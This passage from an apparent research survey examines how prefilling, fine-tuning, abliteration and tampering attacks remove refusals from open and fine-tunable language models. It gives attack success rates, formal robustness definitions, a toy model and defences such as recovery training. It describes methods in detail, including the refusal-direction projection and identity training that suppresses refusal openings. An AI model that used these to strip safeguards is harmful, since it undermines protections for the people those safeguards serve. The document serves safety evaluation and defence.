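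On newer models, the effect can be much larger. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 Alpaca examples. They did the same with two versions that they had first given extra safety training, one on 256 examples of refusals and the other on about 10,000. The table shows the ASR on HEx-PHI. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources because it freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them.

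| Model | Before | After 100 examples, all weights trained | After 100 examples, LoRA | After 5,000 examples, LoRA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| with 256 extra refusals | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% | 58.8% |
| with 10,000 extra refusals | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 31.2% |

Adding more refusals of the usual kind made the model look perfectly safe, but fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples removed most of that safety. Training all the weights is a harsh method, however, and it also cut the first model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 68.6% to 55.0%. A customer would notice that drop and probably not accept it. In the 2023 experiments, too, higher learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage. A careful customer who uses LoRA on a small dataset may remove few of the model's refusals, but the loss grows with the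 amount of data.

Another explanation is gradient conflict, the idea that certain harmless examples push the weights in directions that undo safety training. Guo and colleagues tested it with the 100 Alpaca examples that had the least conflict, as ranked by two published methods. The ASR was still 53% to 71%, compared with 63% to 83% for random examples. Choosing the data carefully therefore reduces the damage, but the damage can occur without conflict. Random drift also doesn't seem to be enough to explain the damage. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that the loss of refusals is too frequent, too fast and too dependent on the training task to result from random changes to the weights.

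Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, look instead at whether the model would have refused the training requests before fine-tuning. Chat models refuse some harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. Training a model to answer these requests can teach it to refuse less in general, and this can carry over to harmful requests. In their experiments, ordinary harmless data that the model was already willing to answer did comparatively modest damage. Fine-tuning a model to reduce needless refusals may therefore be riskier than fine-tuning it to summarise chats.

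### Three stages of a refusal

While these measurements concern what the model writes, Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) studied its internal processing in *No Two Devils Alike*. They divided a refusal into three stages: recognising that the request is harmful, opening with a refusal, and completing that refusal without giving harmful content. They then attacked two copies of Llama-2-7B-Chat, training one on ten harmful answers and the other on ten identity examples. Both averaged about 4.5 on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, so an internal difference between them is unlikely to mean simply that one attack worked better.

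For the first stage, they compared the original model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. If $h^{(\ell)}(x)$ is the activation at layer ℓ just before the answer begins, the difference between the two averages gives a direction that stands for harmfulness:

$$d^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h^{(\ell)}(x_i^{\text{harmful}}) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h^{(\ell)}(x_i^{\text{harmless}})$$

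In the original model, this direction reliably separated the two kinds of request from about the 14th layer to the last. In the version trained on harmful answers, it still separated them in the middle layers but became much less accurate after the 19th. Identity training left the signal almost unchanged.

Both attacks damaged the second stage. The common first words that lost score were mostly refusal words such as "Sorry", and they lost an average of 7.0 points after training on harmful answers and 3.9 after identity training. A loss of 7 points divides a word's odds against an unaffected word by about 1,100, and 3.9 points divides them by about 50. Words that begin a helpful answer gained about 4 points after both attacks, mainly from the upper layers. Only training on harmful answers also weakened the refusal words in layers 18 to 23, roughly where the harm signal faded.

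To test the third stage, Leong and colleagues reversed the prefilling attack by supplying the beginning of a refusal and letting the attacked models continue. Even after 50 tokens of refusal, the models still produced unsafe content about half as often as they did with no prefix. The version with the new identity did worse than the one trained on harmful answers, and a system prompt that called for safe behaviour helped only slightly.

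Leong and colleagues used only one model and ten examples per attack. Tian and colleagues later trained three newer models on 300 harmful answers, which raised the attack success rate (ASR) to between 97% and 98%. Yet they could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly from the activations in the late layers. The two results seem to conflict but may be compatible, because Leong and colleagues applied a direction from the original model to the attacked ones, whereas Tian and colleagues fitted a new detector to each model. The information may survive in a form that the rest of the network no longer uses. Tian and colleagues caution that their result doesn't show that the original safety mechanism is intact.

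Kazdan, Yu and colleagues (2025) give the clearest figures for the third stage in *No, of course I can!*. They measured how often Llama-3-8B-Instruct opened with a refusal, and how often it gave a harmful answer when they forced it to open with a refusal or with something else.

| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Opens with a refusal | Harmful after a refusal opening | Harmful after another opening |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
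| before the attack | 90.7% | 3.7% | 87.0% |
| trained on harmful answers | 3.7% | 78.0% | 97.3% |
| trained on a new identity | 17.3% | 5.0% | 87.3% |

Before any attack, the model gave a harmful answer 87% of the time when its response did not open with a refusal, and prefilling exploits this weakness. Identity training made refusal openings rare but barely changed how often the model answered harmfully after either kind of opening, so its effect was much like prefilling every response. Training on harmful answers also destroyed the model's ability to continue a refusal.

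The identity result contradicts Leong and colleagues, who found that this kind of training damaged the third stage more than training on harmful answers did. The two experiments used different models, and one used 5,000 training examples while the other used ten. Either difference could explain the contradiction. Both experiments found that training on harmful answers damages the third stage, as did Tian and colleagues. After they trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on harmful data about cyberattacks, the model still gave a refusal opening a probability above 90% on 32 of 110 test requests. In 22 of those 32 cases, it began to refuse and then gave harmful content.

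Benign fine-tuning seems to do shallower damage. Guo and colleagues traced the scores of refusal words through the layers of a fine-tuned model. Those scores still rose, but the scores of compliant words rose earlier and higher. Supplying a short refusal opening cut the ASR from 85.7% to 34.9% in the version with 256 extra refusals and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version with 10,000. The larger set may have protected the model's ability to continue a refusal, even though it hadn't protected the opening. Retraining on only ten safety examples brought the ASR back to 0%, which would be surprising if the model could no longer recognise harm.

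Guo and colleagues also copied the final layer's activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. However, the model computes its next-token scores directly from those activations, so the figure should be near 100% wherever in the model the damage was.

A prefill bypasses only the second stage. It leaves the weights unchanged, so the model can still recognise the request as harmful, and a developer can train it to act on that recognition later in the answer. Fine-tuning can damage all three stages, including those the model would need for such a recovery. A fine-tuning attack that affects only the opening tokens is easier to counter, for instance by having the original model write them. But the conference version of *No, of Course I Can!* (Kazdan, Puri and colleagues, 2026) showed that some fine-tuning attacks also affect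 later tokens and get past that defence.

### Abliteration, a weight edit without training

Abliteration builds on a discovery by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. In 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters, they found one direction in the activations that controlled refusal. They found it much as Leong and colleagues found theirs, by subtracting the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. With $\hat{r}$ for that direction, scaled to length 1, they removed it from an activation *h* by computing

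$$h' = h - \hat{r}\,\hat{r}^{\top} h$$

The product $\hat{r}^{\top}h$ measures the activation's component in the refusal direction. Subtracting that multiple of $\hat{r}$ from $h$ removes the component and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. When the researchers did this at every layer and every token, the models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added the direction instead, the models refused harmless requests, including a question about the health benefits of yoga. Since both changes affected refusal, the direction seems to be a cause of it and not just a by-product.

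Editing the weights so that no layer can write in that direction makes the same deletion permanent. Arditi and colleagues prove that the two versions are equivalent. The edit uses no gradient descent and no examples of harmful answers. On the HarmBench benchmark, the edited Qwen 7B had an ASR of 79.2%. The edited Llama-2-7B had an ASR of 22.6% with its default system prompt and 79.9% without it, and anyone who has the weights can leave the prompt out.

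Abliteration is a boundary case. It changes the weights, but it can't be done through a fine-tuning API, and it has the same effect as an intervention that leaves the weights alone. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) treats the two as interchangeable in effect but as different threats. The intervention requires control over the program while it runs, while abliteration produces an altered model that people can copy and share. A definition of tamper resistance that covered only changes to the weights would miss the intervention.

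In the three-stage account, abliteration probably stops a model's recognition of harm from leading to a refusal. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025) cites a finding by Zhao and colleagues that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, and that jailbreaks can suppress refusal without changing the model's internal assessment of harm. Unlike prefilling, abliteration acts at every token, so it could also suppress a refusal that would otherwise begin halfway through an answer.

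Later work has qualified the claim about a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared refusals from 11 test sets and found a different direction for each. But the directions overlapped heavily, and deleting a shared direction still suppressed refusals of every type. The edit may also have more side effects than first reported. Arditi and colleagues reported little effect on other abilities, but *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) reports changes in how models make decisions, measured by how often they bet on a rise when the evidence is almost evenly balanced.

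Newer open-weight models are not consistently harder to abliterate, according to *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026), which compared Qwen3.8, Gemma 4 and two other recent families with their predecessors.

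## Whether either kind of robustness implies the other

Robustness to prefilling and robustness to fine-tuning are formally different requirements, and a model could meet either one and fail the other. In practice, there are reasons to expect a link. The two attacks often break the same models and may exploit the same flaw. A change to the weights can also imitate a prefill, and models that resist one kind of attack tend to resist other kinds.

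### Two definitions

Let $H_\theta(x, p)$ be the probability that a model with weights θ produces harmful content when the request is *x* and the answer already begins with the opening *p*. This covers only what the model adds, since the opening may itself be harmful. Prefill robustness keeps the weights fixed and requires a low probability of harm after every opening up to *K* tokens long:

$$\max_{x}\;\max_{|p|\le K}\; H_\theta(x,p)\;\le\;\varepsilon$$

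Here ε is the highest probability of harm the developer will accept. The definition follows Qi and colleagues, who want a model to be unlikely to finish a harmful answer after being given any number of its first tokens, or at least up to a large number. It is slightly broader than theirs because it also covers openings that aren't taken from a particular harmful answer, such as a generic offer to help.

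No one can check this condition exhaustively, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{25}$ five-token openings. Testers have to pick a few, and Struppek and colleagues found that the choice matters a lot.

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) proposes defining robustness to fine-tuning in terms of the attacker's training budget. The defender chooses a measure of harm and a threshold φ. A model has strong resistance if its harm never exceeds φ, however long the attacker trains it. It has weak resistance if exceeding φ takes more training steps than the attacker's budget allows. *Representation Noising* (2024) expresses the goal as maximising the smallest number of steps that a successful attack needs.

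Write $R_B(\theta)$ for all the sets of weights that an attacker can reach from θ with a training budget *B*. Fine-tuning robustness then requires

$$\max_{\theta' \in R_B(\theta)}\;\max_{x}\; H_{\theta'}(x,\varnothing)\;\le\;\varphi$$

where ∅ means that no one has supplied an opening.

Strong resistance corresponds to an unlimited *B*. Taken literally, it is probably impossible for ordinary published weights, because an attacker with unlimited training could overwrite them completely. Rosati and colleagues assume that the attacker lacks the resources to train a model from scratch, and they suggest cryptographic locks on the weights as one way to achieve strong resistance. Without such a lock, a claim of fine-tuning robustness means little unless it includes the attacker's training budget.

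A model that answers every request with nonsense would meet both conditions, so Rosati and colleagues add that a defended model must do about as well as before on harmless tasks and must resist harmful data that the defender has not seen. Ideally, people should still be able to train it for harmless purposes, because otherwise even well-meaning users would want to undo the defence. The framework does not address jailbreaks and assumes that the model is already safe in normal use.

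When *K* and *B* are both 0, the two conditions reduce to the same one, which is low harm on a plain request to the released model. Beyond that they diverge. Prefill robustness covers many openings at one set of weights, while fine-tuning robustness covers many sets of weights with no opening. An attacker who has the weights can vary both, so an open-weight model needs a stricter condition:

$$\max_{\theta' \in R_B(\theta)}\;\max_{x}\;\max_{|p|\le K}\; H_{\theta'}(x,p)\;\le\;\varepsilon$$

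A model can meet the first two conditions separately and still fail this one. For example, a small amount of fine-tuning might do no visible harm but weaken the model's ability to recover from a prefill.

### A toy model with two numbers

A toy model with only two parameters can illustrate how a model can have one kind of robustness without the other. The parameter values are invented and don't describe a real network.

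The number *a* controls whether the model refuses at the start, which it does with probability σ(*a*), where σ is the sigmoid function. If the model starts to comply, the number *b* controls whether it recovers and refuses after all, which it does with probability σ(*b*). A plain request leads to harm only if both safeguards fail, while a prefill skips the first one:

$$H_{\text{plain}} = (1-\sigma(a))(1-\sigma(b)) \qquad\qquad H_{\text{prefill}} = 1-\sigma(b)$$

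A fine-tuning attack trains the model to give the harmful answer, which means reducing the loss

$$L = -\log(1-\sigma(a)) - \log(1-\sigma(b))$$

The derivative of this loss is σ(*a*) with respect to *a* and σ(*b*) with respect to *b*. A gradient step of size η therefore subtracts ησ(*a*) from *a* and ησ(*b*) from *b*. The table shows the effect of eight steps on three versions of the model. The step size is 1 for the first two and 0.05 for the third.

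| Toy model | Harm on a plain request | Harm under prefilling | Harm on a plain request after eight training steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shallow (*a* = 5, *b* = −3) | 0.6% | 95% | 70% |
| Deep (*a* = 5, *b* = 5) | 0.004% | 0.7% | 53% |
| Shallow, with steps 20 times smaller | 0.6% | 95% | 1% |

The deep model almost always recovers from a prefill, but eight steps of fine-tuning still make it harmful about half the time. Each step weakens both safeguards at once, so the second safeguard delays the attack by only about two steps. Harm passes 10% on the third step in the shallow model and on the fifth in the deep one.

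The attack also has a larger gradient on the deep model. The derivative is 0.99 at *b* = 5 but only 0.05 at *b* = −3, where the model is already very unlikely to recover. A real model should behave similarly. Safety training that makes the later tokens of a harmful answer improbable also raises the loss on those tokens, so fine-tuning on the same answer produces larger gradients from them.

The third version represents a defence that slows down harmful training. It survives the eight steps, but the defence doesn't change *b*, so prefilling works as well as before. After 160 of the smaller steps, harm on a plain request still reaches about two-thirds. An attacker could get there faster by raising the learning rate, unless that ruined the model. Rosati and colleagues therefore recommend testing defences across a range of learning rates, from those too low to teach the model anything up to those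 high enough to make it useless.

Recovery helps against some fine-tuning attacks. If the attacker's data trains only the opening, *a* falls and *b* doesn't change. After eight steps of size 1, harm on a plain request is then 69% in the shallow model and 0.5% in the deep one.

The toy model also illustrates why open-weight models need the stricter joint condition. After four steps of the full attack, the deep model gives a harmful answer to a plain request 5.5% of the time. Adding a prefill raises this to 23%.

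In a real network, unlike in the toy model, the same weights contribute to both refusal and recovery. Training on openings alone could therefore also damage recovery, and a defence against fine-tuning could happen to improve it. The toy model shows that the two kinds of robustness can be separate, but how separate they are in practice depends on the network and its training.

### The argument from a shared cause

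Qi and colleagues argue that prefilling and fine-tuning both exploit shallow safety alignment, since an attacker can either supply the first few tokens of the answer or train the model to change them. On this view, safety training that also covers later tokens should help against both attacks.

Their best evidence for the fine-tuning half of the argument is the experiment in which they penalised changes to the first five tokens. Ordinary fine-tuning on 100 harmful answers raised the attack success rate (ASR) of Llama-2-7B-Chat to 88.9%. The ASR was 4.6% with a strong penalty on those five tokens and a weak one on the rest, and 86.2% with the weak penalty at every position.

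But the same experiment shows why the two goals remain separate despite their shared cause. The penalty keeps the opening of a response close to what the original model would produce, but it doesn't teach the model to recover from a harmful start. The original model was already vulnerable to prefilling, and the penalty should leave the model about as vulnerable as before. A provider can therefore protect a model with shallow safety training from fine-tuning without deepening that training.

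Making the model less shallow only partly protects it against fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues found that a model trained on safety recovery examples withstood fine-tuning somewhat better, but fine-tuning on harmful data still made it unsafe. A possible reason comes from the toy model, where shallowness accounts for all of the weakness to prefilling but only a small part of the weakness to fine-tuning.

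There is also evidence that fine-tuning changes more than the opening of a response. Leong and colleagues also measured how far each of their two attacks moved the activations of Llama-2-7B-Chat. Training on harmful answers moved them much further for harmful requests than for harmless ones, while identity training moved them by similar amounts for both. So training on harmful answers changes how the model processes harmful requests in particular. If two fine-tuning attacks affect the same model so differently, a single flaw probably can't explain both prefilling and all fine-tuning attacks.

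Qi and colleagues suggest that safety may have more than one kind of depth, and that how well it survives later training may be separate from how far it extends into the answer. Because the two vulnerabilities share a cause, there is good reason to expect a defence against one attack to help somewhat against the other, but the shared cause does not guarantee that the defence will be sufficient against both.

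### The argument from imitation

A more mathematical argument is that prefilling is a special case of changing the weights. For any opening an attacker supplies, some change to the weights would have the same effect. A model that stayed safe under every change to its weights would therefore also stay safe under prefilling.

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove a result of this kind for transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer consists of a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention layer gathers information from earlier tokens and a feed-forward network processes the result. Extra text in the context changes the input to the feed-forward network from a vector *z* to another vector, $z_C$. If *W* is the network's first weight matrix, the following change to *W* has the same effect as the extra text:

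$$\Delta W = \frac{W\,(z_C - z)\,z^{\top}}{\lVert z \rVert^2}$$

To check this, multiply the new weights by the old input. Since $z^{\top}z = \lVert z \rVert^2$, the result is

$$(W + \Delta W)\,z = Wz + W(z_C - z) = W z_C$$

which is what the original weights would have computed with the extra text present. The change is also a simple one. It has rank one, meaning that two vectors are enough to specify it, and it is the smallest change to *W* that produces this match.

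In real transformers, part of the signal bypasses the feed-forward network. The original proof corrects for this with bias terms, which models such as Gemma and Llama don't have. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) corrects for it by changing the scale of the network's output instead. The paper proves that this method works one layer at a time through the whole model, as long as certain intermediate values are not zero. It also tests the method on two small Gemma 3 models with a prompt asking for a weather forecast for Mars in the voice of an annoyed robot. With the adjusted weights and no prompt, the models generated the same text as the originals did with the prompt, and the token scores were almost identical.

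Neither paper is about safety, but the theorem applies to any stretch of context, including a response opening written by an attacker. The only exception is the token the model is currently reading.

This result differs from fine-tuning, however, because the required change to the weights depends on the current token. Goldwaser and colleagues had to recompute it for every token the model generated, whereas fine-tuning produces one set of weights and uses it for every token and request. Dherin and colleagues do approximate the changing updates with a single fixed one to compress prompts, but they tested this on models trained to learn linear functions, which is very different from imitating the effect of a harmful opening in a chat model.

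A cruder kind of imitation needs only one fixed update. The attacker trains the model to write the opening itself. Suppose the new weights θ′ make an opening *p* almost certain and leave the continuation unchanged. Then

$$H_{\theta'}(x,\varnothing) \approx H_\theta(x,p)$$

Identity training, which teaches the model to begin by agreeing, comes close to this. In the experiment by Kazdan and colleagues, it made refusal openings rare but barely changed what followed either kind of opening. Their figures imply that the trained model gave harmful answers to about 73% of plain requests, compared with the 87% that an attacker would get by preventing the refusal opening every time.

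This means that a model that fails under prefilling also fails under fine-tuning if the attacker has the resources to train it to write the same opening. So a model that withstands fine-tuning must either recover from harmful openings or be hard to train to write them. A defence that slows down harmful training, as in the third version of the toy model, makes the model harder to train to write these openings. It can protect against fine-tuning without making the model more robust to prefilling.

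Robustness to fine-tuning implies robustness to prefilled responses, but not the reverse. A prefill can't reproduce the effect of every change to the weights, because it only adds text for the existing weights to process. Fine-tuning can remove the model's tendency to recover from a harmful prefill, or teach it something it did not know.

The argument also requires robustness to every update, which no experiment can show. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) show in *TAMPERBENCH* how much results can depend on the attack. They tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five with added defences, against nine attacks. For each combination they searched over 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by no more than a tenth. On a harm scale from 0 to 1, every model scored above 0.74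 under at least one attack.

They also tuned defences against a weakened attack, which used at most 64 training steps and data that was 2% harmful. Tuning a defence called Booster reduced Qwen3-8B's harm score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against a full-strength attack, none of the tuned defences got the harm score below 0.82. Such results seem to be common. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that developers often report that their defences resist thousands of training steps or more, while the best defence under independent testing lasts only several hundred.

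A report that a model withstood certain fine-tuning attacks is weak evidence that it would withstand others, and even weaker evidence that it would withstand prefilling, which is not one of the nine attacks in the benchmark.

### The argument from correlation

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, attacked many models in many ways to see whether the models that withstand changes to their weights also withstand other attacks. Their idea comes from safety engineering, where a building has to withstand several times the load its designers expect. Similarly, a developer who can't foresee every malicious prompt might learn something from attacks harsher than any prompt.

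Most of their experiments concern unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct to remove hazardous biological knowledge, and saved eight versions from each method as training progressed. Including one published model, they had 65 models. They measured how much each attack raised each model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the removed knowledge.

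Five attacks changed only the input, for example with optimised suffixes like those of GCG or with prompts that another model wrote. Six were tampering attacks. Two of these disturbed the model's internal activations, one deleted 15% of the weights, one fine-tuned the model on harmless text, and two fine-tuned it on biology papers, with LoRA or by training all the weights.

Success with one kind of attack helped predict success with the other. The success of disturbing activations, deleting weights and fine-tuning on harmless text all correlated with the success of input attacks. In a regression with four predictors of the worst input attack, adding tampering results raised the correlation between predictions and outcomes from 0.77 to 0.83. The better of the two biology fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute contributed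 an input attack that the rest of the team could not see, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models.

Che and colleagues also used principal component analysis, which looks for a few underlying patterns in a large table of results. Three patterns accounted for 89% of the variation in success across the 11 attacks, which they take as a sign that the attacks exploit related mechanisms. But if robustness were a single property, one pattern should be enough, and the largest of the three separated the two biology fine-tuning attacks from all the others. Input attacks correlated strongly with one another, at 0.78 to 0.97, while tampering attacks correlated more weakly and less consistently, both with one another and with input attacks. The researchers conclude that tampering probes models through different mechanisms, which is part of why they find it useful.

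The results for individual models show the separation more directly. The table gives the accuracy of the best version from each of five methods on the biology questions, where random guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | No attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, before unlearning | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
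| PullBack & proJect | 31% | 32% | 64% |
| Representation noising | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| Random misdirection for unlearning (RMU) | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |

In the second, third and fourth rows, input attacks recovered almost nothing, while tampering recovered most of what the model had lost. For six of the eight methods, a single gradient step on 64 examples raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points. One method, TAR, resisted most of the fine-tuning attacks, but its models could barely write fluent text.

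Results on the two tests can be correlated across models despite such gaps. A correlation means that models which do relatively well on one test tend to do relatively well on the other, whereas a safety goal requires a particular model to stay below a set level of harm. For example, take three versions of the toy model with *a* = 5 and with *b* equal to −3, 1 and 5. Under prefilling, their rates of harm are 95%, 27% and 0.7%. After eight steps of fine-tuning, their rates on a plain request are 70%, 63% and 53%. The correlation between the two sets of rates is 0.94, so the prefilling results predict very well which model withstands fine-tuning best. But all three models fail badly after fine-tuning, including the one that almost never fails under prefilling.

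Some of the correlation in the unlearning experiments may also come from how the researchers measured attack success. A model saved early in training has lost little knowledge, so no attack can raise its accuracy much, while a later version has more to regain. This alone would make the gains from different attacks rise together. Che and colleagues gave more weight to models with more successful unlearning, which should reduce the problem but not remove it. The 65 models are also not independent, since most come from training runs that each supplied eight snapshots.

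The finding that fine-tuning works at least as well as input attacks is more reliable, and it agrees with the argument from imitation. A developer can therefore use fine-tuning to get a cautious estimate of how badly a model could behave. However, fine-tuning succeeded against nearly every usable model in the study, so the estimate was nearly always high. The study had no model that withstood fine-tuning and still worked well, which is the case most relevant to whether one kind of robustness implies the other.

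The choice of attacks and the test format are two further reasons not to extend these results to prefilling. None of the five input attacks was a prefilling attack, and the researchers designed them to bring out knowledge in general instead of forcing a particular answer. A multiple-choice test leaves little room for a model to start complying and then recover.

The researchers ran a smaller set of experiments on refusal, using nine existing models derived from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Fine-tuning again did better than the best input attack, except on a model whose makers had already removed its refusals. Tampering success did not clearly correlate with the success of the five input attacks, though nine models are too few to settle whether a correlation exists. It did correlate with the success of Cascade, a commercial attack that works over several turns of conversation.

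*TAMPERBENCH* also compares attacks on refusals. One of its nine attacks disturbs internal representations while the model runs, without changing the weights. In models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, Hossain and colleagues found that this attack increased harm much less than fine-tuning did. The attack differs from prefilling, but the result confirms that models which are easy to retrain can be fairly resistant to an attack that involves no retraining.

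### Which goal applies at each level of access

If outsiders can reach a model only through a chat window, the developer needs the probability of harm to be low for any request a user might write. Neither formal condition is strictly necessary for this, but prefill robustness is still useful because resampling and adversarial suffixes can lead the model to write a harmful opening itself. If the service also lets users write the start of the model's answer, prefill robustness is required. Resistance to fine-tuning doesn't help in either case unless someone steals the weights.

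Murphy and colleagues point out that models offered through a fine-tuning service would remain open to attack even if developers completely solved jailbreaking through prompts. Fine-tuning may also be more attractive to a serious attacker because it can leave the model's abilities intact, which few jailbreak prompts do. But the provider controls the training, which limits the weights a customer can reach, so the provider doesn't need a model that could withstand arbitrary training on someone else's computer.

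A provider that lets customers fine-tune its model has a reason to want prefill robustness even if it never accepts partial answers. A customer can train the model to begin its answers compliantly using examples that contain nothing harmful, as identity training does. The damage then depends on how well the model can recover after such an opening, which made the difference between 69% and 0.5% in the toy model. Recovery gives much less protection against a customer who gets complete harmful answers past the provider's filters, because that data also trains the model not to recover.

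Open-weight models need to meet the joint condition, in which harm stays low after every opening and at every set of weights within the attacker's budget. Developers have fewer ways to achieve this because, as Hossain and colleagues note, defences that act during or after fine-tuning depend on control over that process. Only protection built in before release can help. Defending only against fine-tuning would achieve little, because an attacker who finds it too expensive can prefill the response instead, which takes no training data or gradient steps.

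## Models trained to withstand prefilling, tested with fine-tuning

Training can make a model much more resistant to prefilling. The most completely tested method uses safety recovery examples, in which a harmful answer switches to a refusal partway through. Other methods change how the model represents harmful text internally. They do well against prefilling but give at best partial protection against fine-tuning on harmful data.

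### Training on safety recovery examples

Qi and colleagues built 256 training triplets (*x*, *h*, *r*), each consisting of a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. Llama-2-7B-Chat, the model they meant to protect, generated the refusals, and a copy of it that had lost its safeguards through fine-tuning generated the harmful answers.

For each item, the training program picks a number *k*, puts the first *k* tokens of the harmful answer at the start of the response, and trains the model to write the refusal after them. Half the time *k* is 0, which makes an ordinary refusal example. Otherwise the program picks *k* uniformly at random from 1 to 100.

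A model trained only on these items might start refusing everything. The researchers therefore added harmless instructions from Alpaca, with answers that the original model had written, so that the model would keep answering them as before. The full objective is

$$L = \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\big]$$

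where $h_{\le k}$ is the fragment of the harmful answer, *x′* is a harmless instruction, *y′* is the original model's answer to it, and 𝔼 stands for an average over the training data. The weight α was 0.2, and each batch had 16 safety items and 64 harmless ones. Ten passes through the 256 triplets at that rate take only 160 updates.

The harmful fragment serves only as context, and the loss counts only the tokens of the refusal, so the model isn't trained to write the harmful part. Because the probabilities for the next token add up to 1, making a refusal more likely after the fragment also makes the harmful continuation less likely. Even a small chance of refusal at each token accumulates over a long response. If a model had a 2% chance of breaking off at each token, it would get through 100 tokens of harmful text only about 13% of the time.

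After this training, the model's predictions differed much more from the base model's at the later tokens of harmful answers. The run was short, so this result counts against the idea that later tokens are hard to train because of their position. It better fits the account by Lyu and colleagues, which implies that a model should readily learn such an unexpected refusal. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval, which compares its answers with those of an older OpenAI model, fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

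The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for attacks that leave the weights alone.

| Attack | Original model | After recovery training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prefill of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefill of 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| Prefill of 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| Prefill of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Decoding exploit, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Decoding exploit, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |
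| GCG suffix, HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG suffix, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |

The decoding exploit never uses a temperature above 1, so it is closer to a test of resampling than of high temperatures. Recovery training should help against it, as it does against prefilling, by making harmful content less likely after an unusual opening.

The training helped less against GCG, which adds an optimised suffix to the request. On HEx-PHI, the suffixes still worked half as often as before. This would make sense if a suffix keeps influencing the model after the opening of the response, as Ben-Tov and colleagues found on a different model.

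The prefilling results probably show the method at its best. The longest prefill in the test had 40 tokens, well within the 100 tokens covered in training. The judge also scored harmfulness from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack, so an answer with some harmful detail could still count as safe.

### The same model after fine-tuning

Qi and colleagues then fine-tuned both versions of the model on harmful and harmless data. They repeated each run with a warm-up, in which the learning rate rises to its full value over the first ten updates.

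| Fine-tuning data | Original | Recovery-trained | Original, with warm-up | Recovery-trained, with warm-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 harmful answers | 88.9% | 55.2% | 89.4% | 51.5% |
| Identity examples | 79.5% | 53.9% | 44.8% | 37.0% |
| Backdoor, tested with the secret phrase | 90.9% | 80.0% | 80.5% | 83.6% |
| Chat summaries | 23.4% | 2.1% | 3.8% | 0.6% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.8% | 3.3% | 1.5% |
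| Grade-school mathematics | 3.3% | 0.9% | 2.9% | 0.9% |

Recovery training cut the success rate of five-token prefills by 93%, but that of fine-tuning on harmful answers by only 38%. The remaining 55.2% success rate came from a single fine-tuning setup, with 25 passes through 100 examples, and an attacker who tried other learning rates or trained for longer could probably do better.

The identity result is more surprising, because the ASR fell only from 79.5% to 53.9%. If identity training changed only the opening, a model that could recover from a bad opening should have stayed safe, as it did in the toy model.

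So identity training must have damaged the ability to recover as well. This agrees with Leong and colleagues, who found that identity training damaged the same Llama-2 model's ability to complete a refusal. Kazdan and colleagues found no such damage in Llama-3-8B, so recovery training might hold up better there, but they didn't test a recovery-trained model.

Recovery training barely helped against the backdoor. With the warm-up, the recovery-trained model was slightly worse than the original, though the three-point difference may be noise.

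Fine-tuning on harmless data is the exception. After training on chat summaries, the original model gave harmful answers to 23.4% of requests and the recovery-trained one to 2.1%. But this advantage depends heavily on how the fine-tuning begins. With the ten-step warm-up, the original model gave harmful answers to only 3.8% of requests, and it lost almost none of its skill at the summaries. Most of the damage from harmless data comes in the first few updates, so making those updates smaller prevents much of it without any special safety training. A provider can require a warm-up if it runs the fine-tuning itself, but not if users download the weights and choose their own settings.

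It's also unclear how much of the improvement came from the recovery examples, because the new model was also trained on ordinary refusals and harmless data, and the original was trained on neither. Guo and colleagues trained a newer Llama model on 256 extra ordinary refusals, and fine-tuning it on 100 harmless examples still removed most of its safety. This suggests that the recovery examples matter, but Guo and colleagues used a different model and harsher fine-tuning.

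Qi and colleagues could not repeat Meta's safety training from scratch, so they added recovery examples to a finished model. They consider this a suboptimal version of their method. The effect of recovery examples might survive fine-tuning better if they were mixed into the original safety training, but these experiments don't test that.

### Longer prefills

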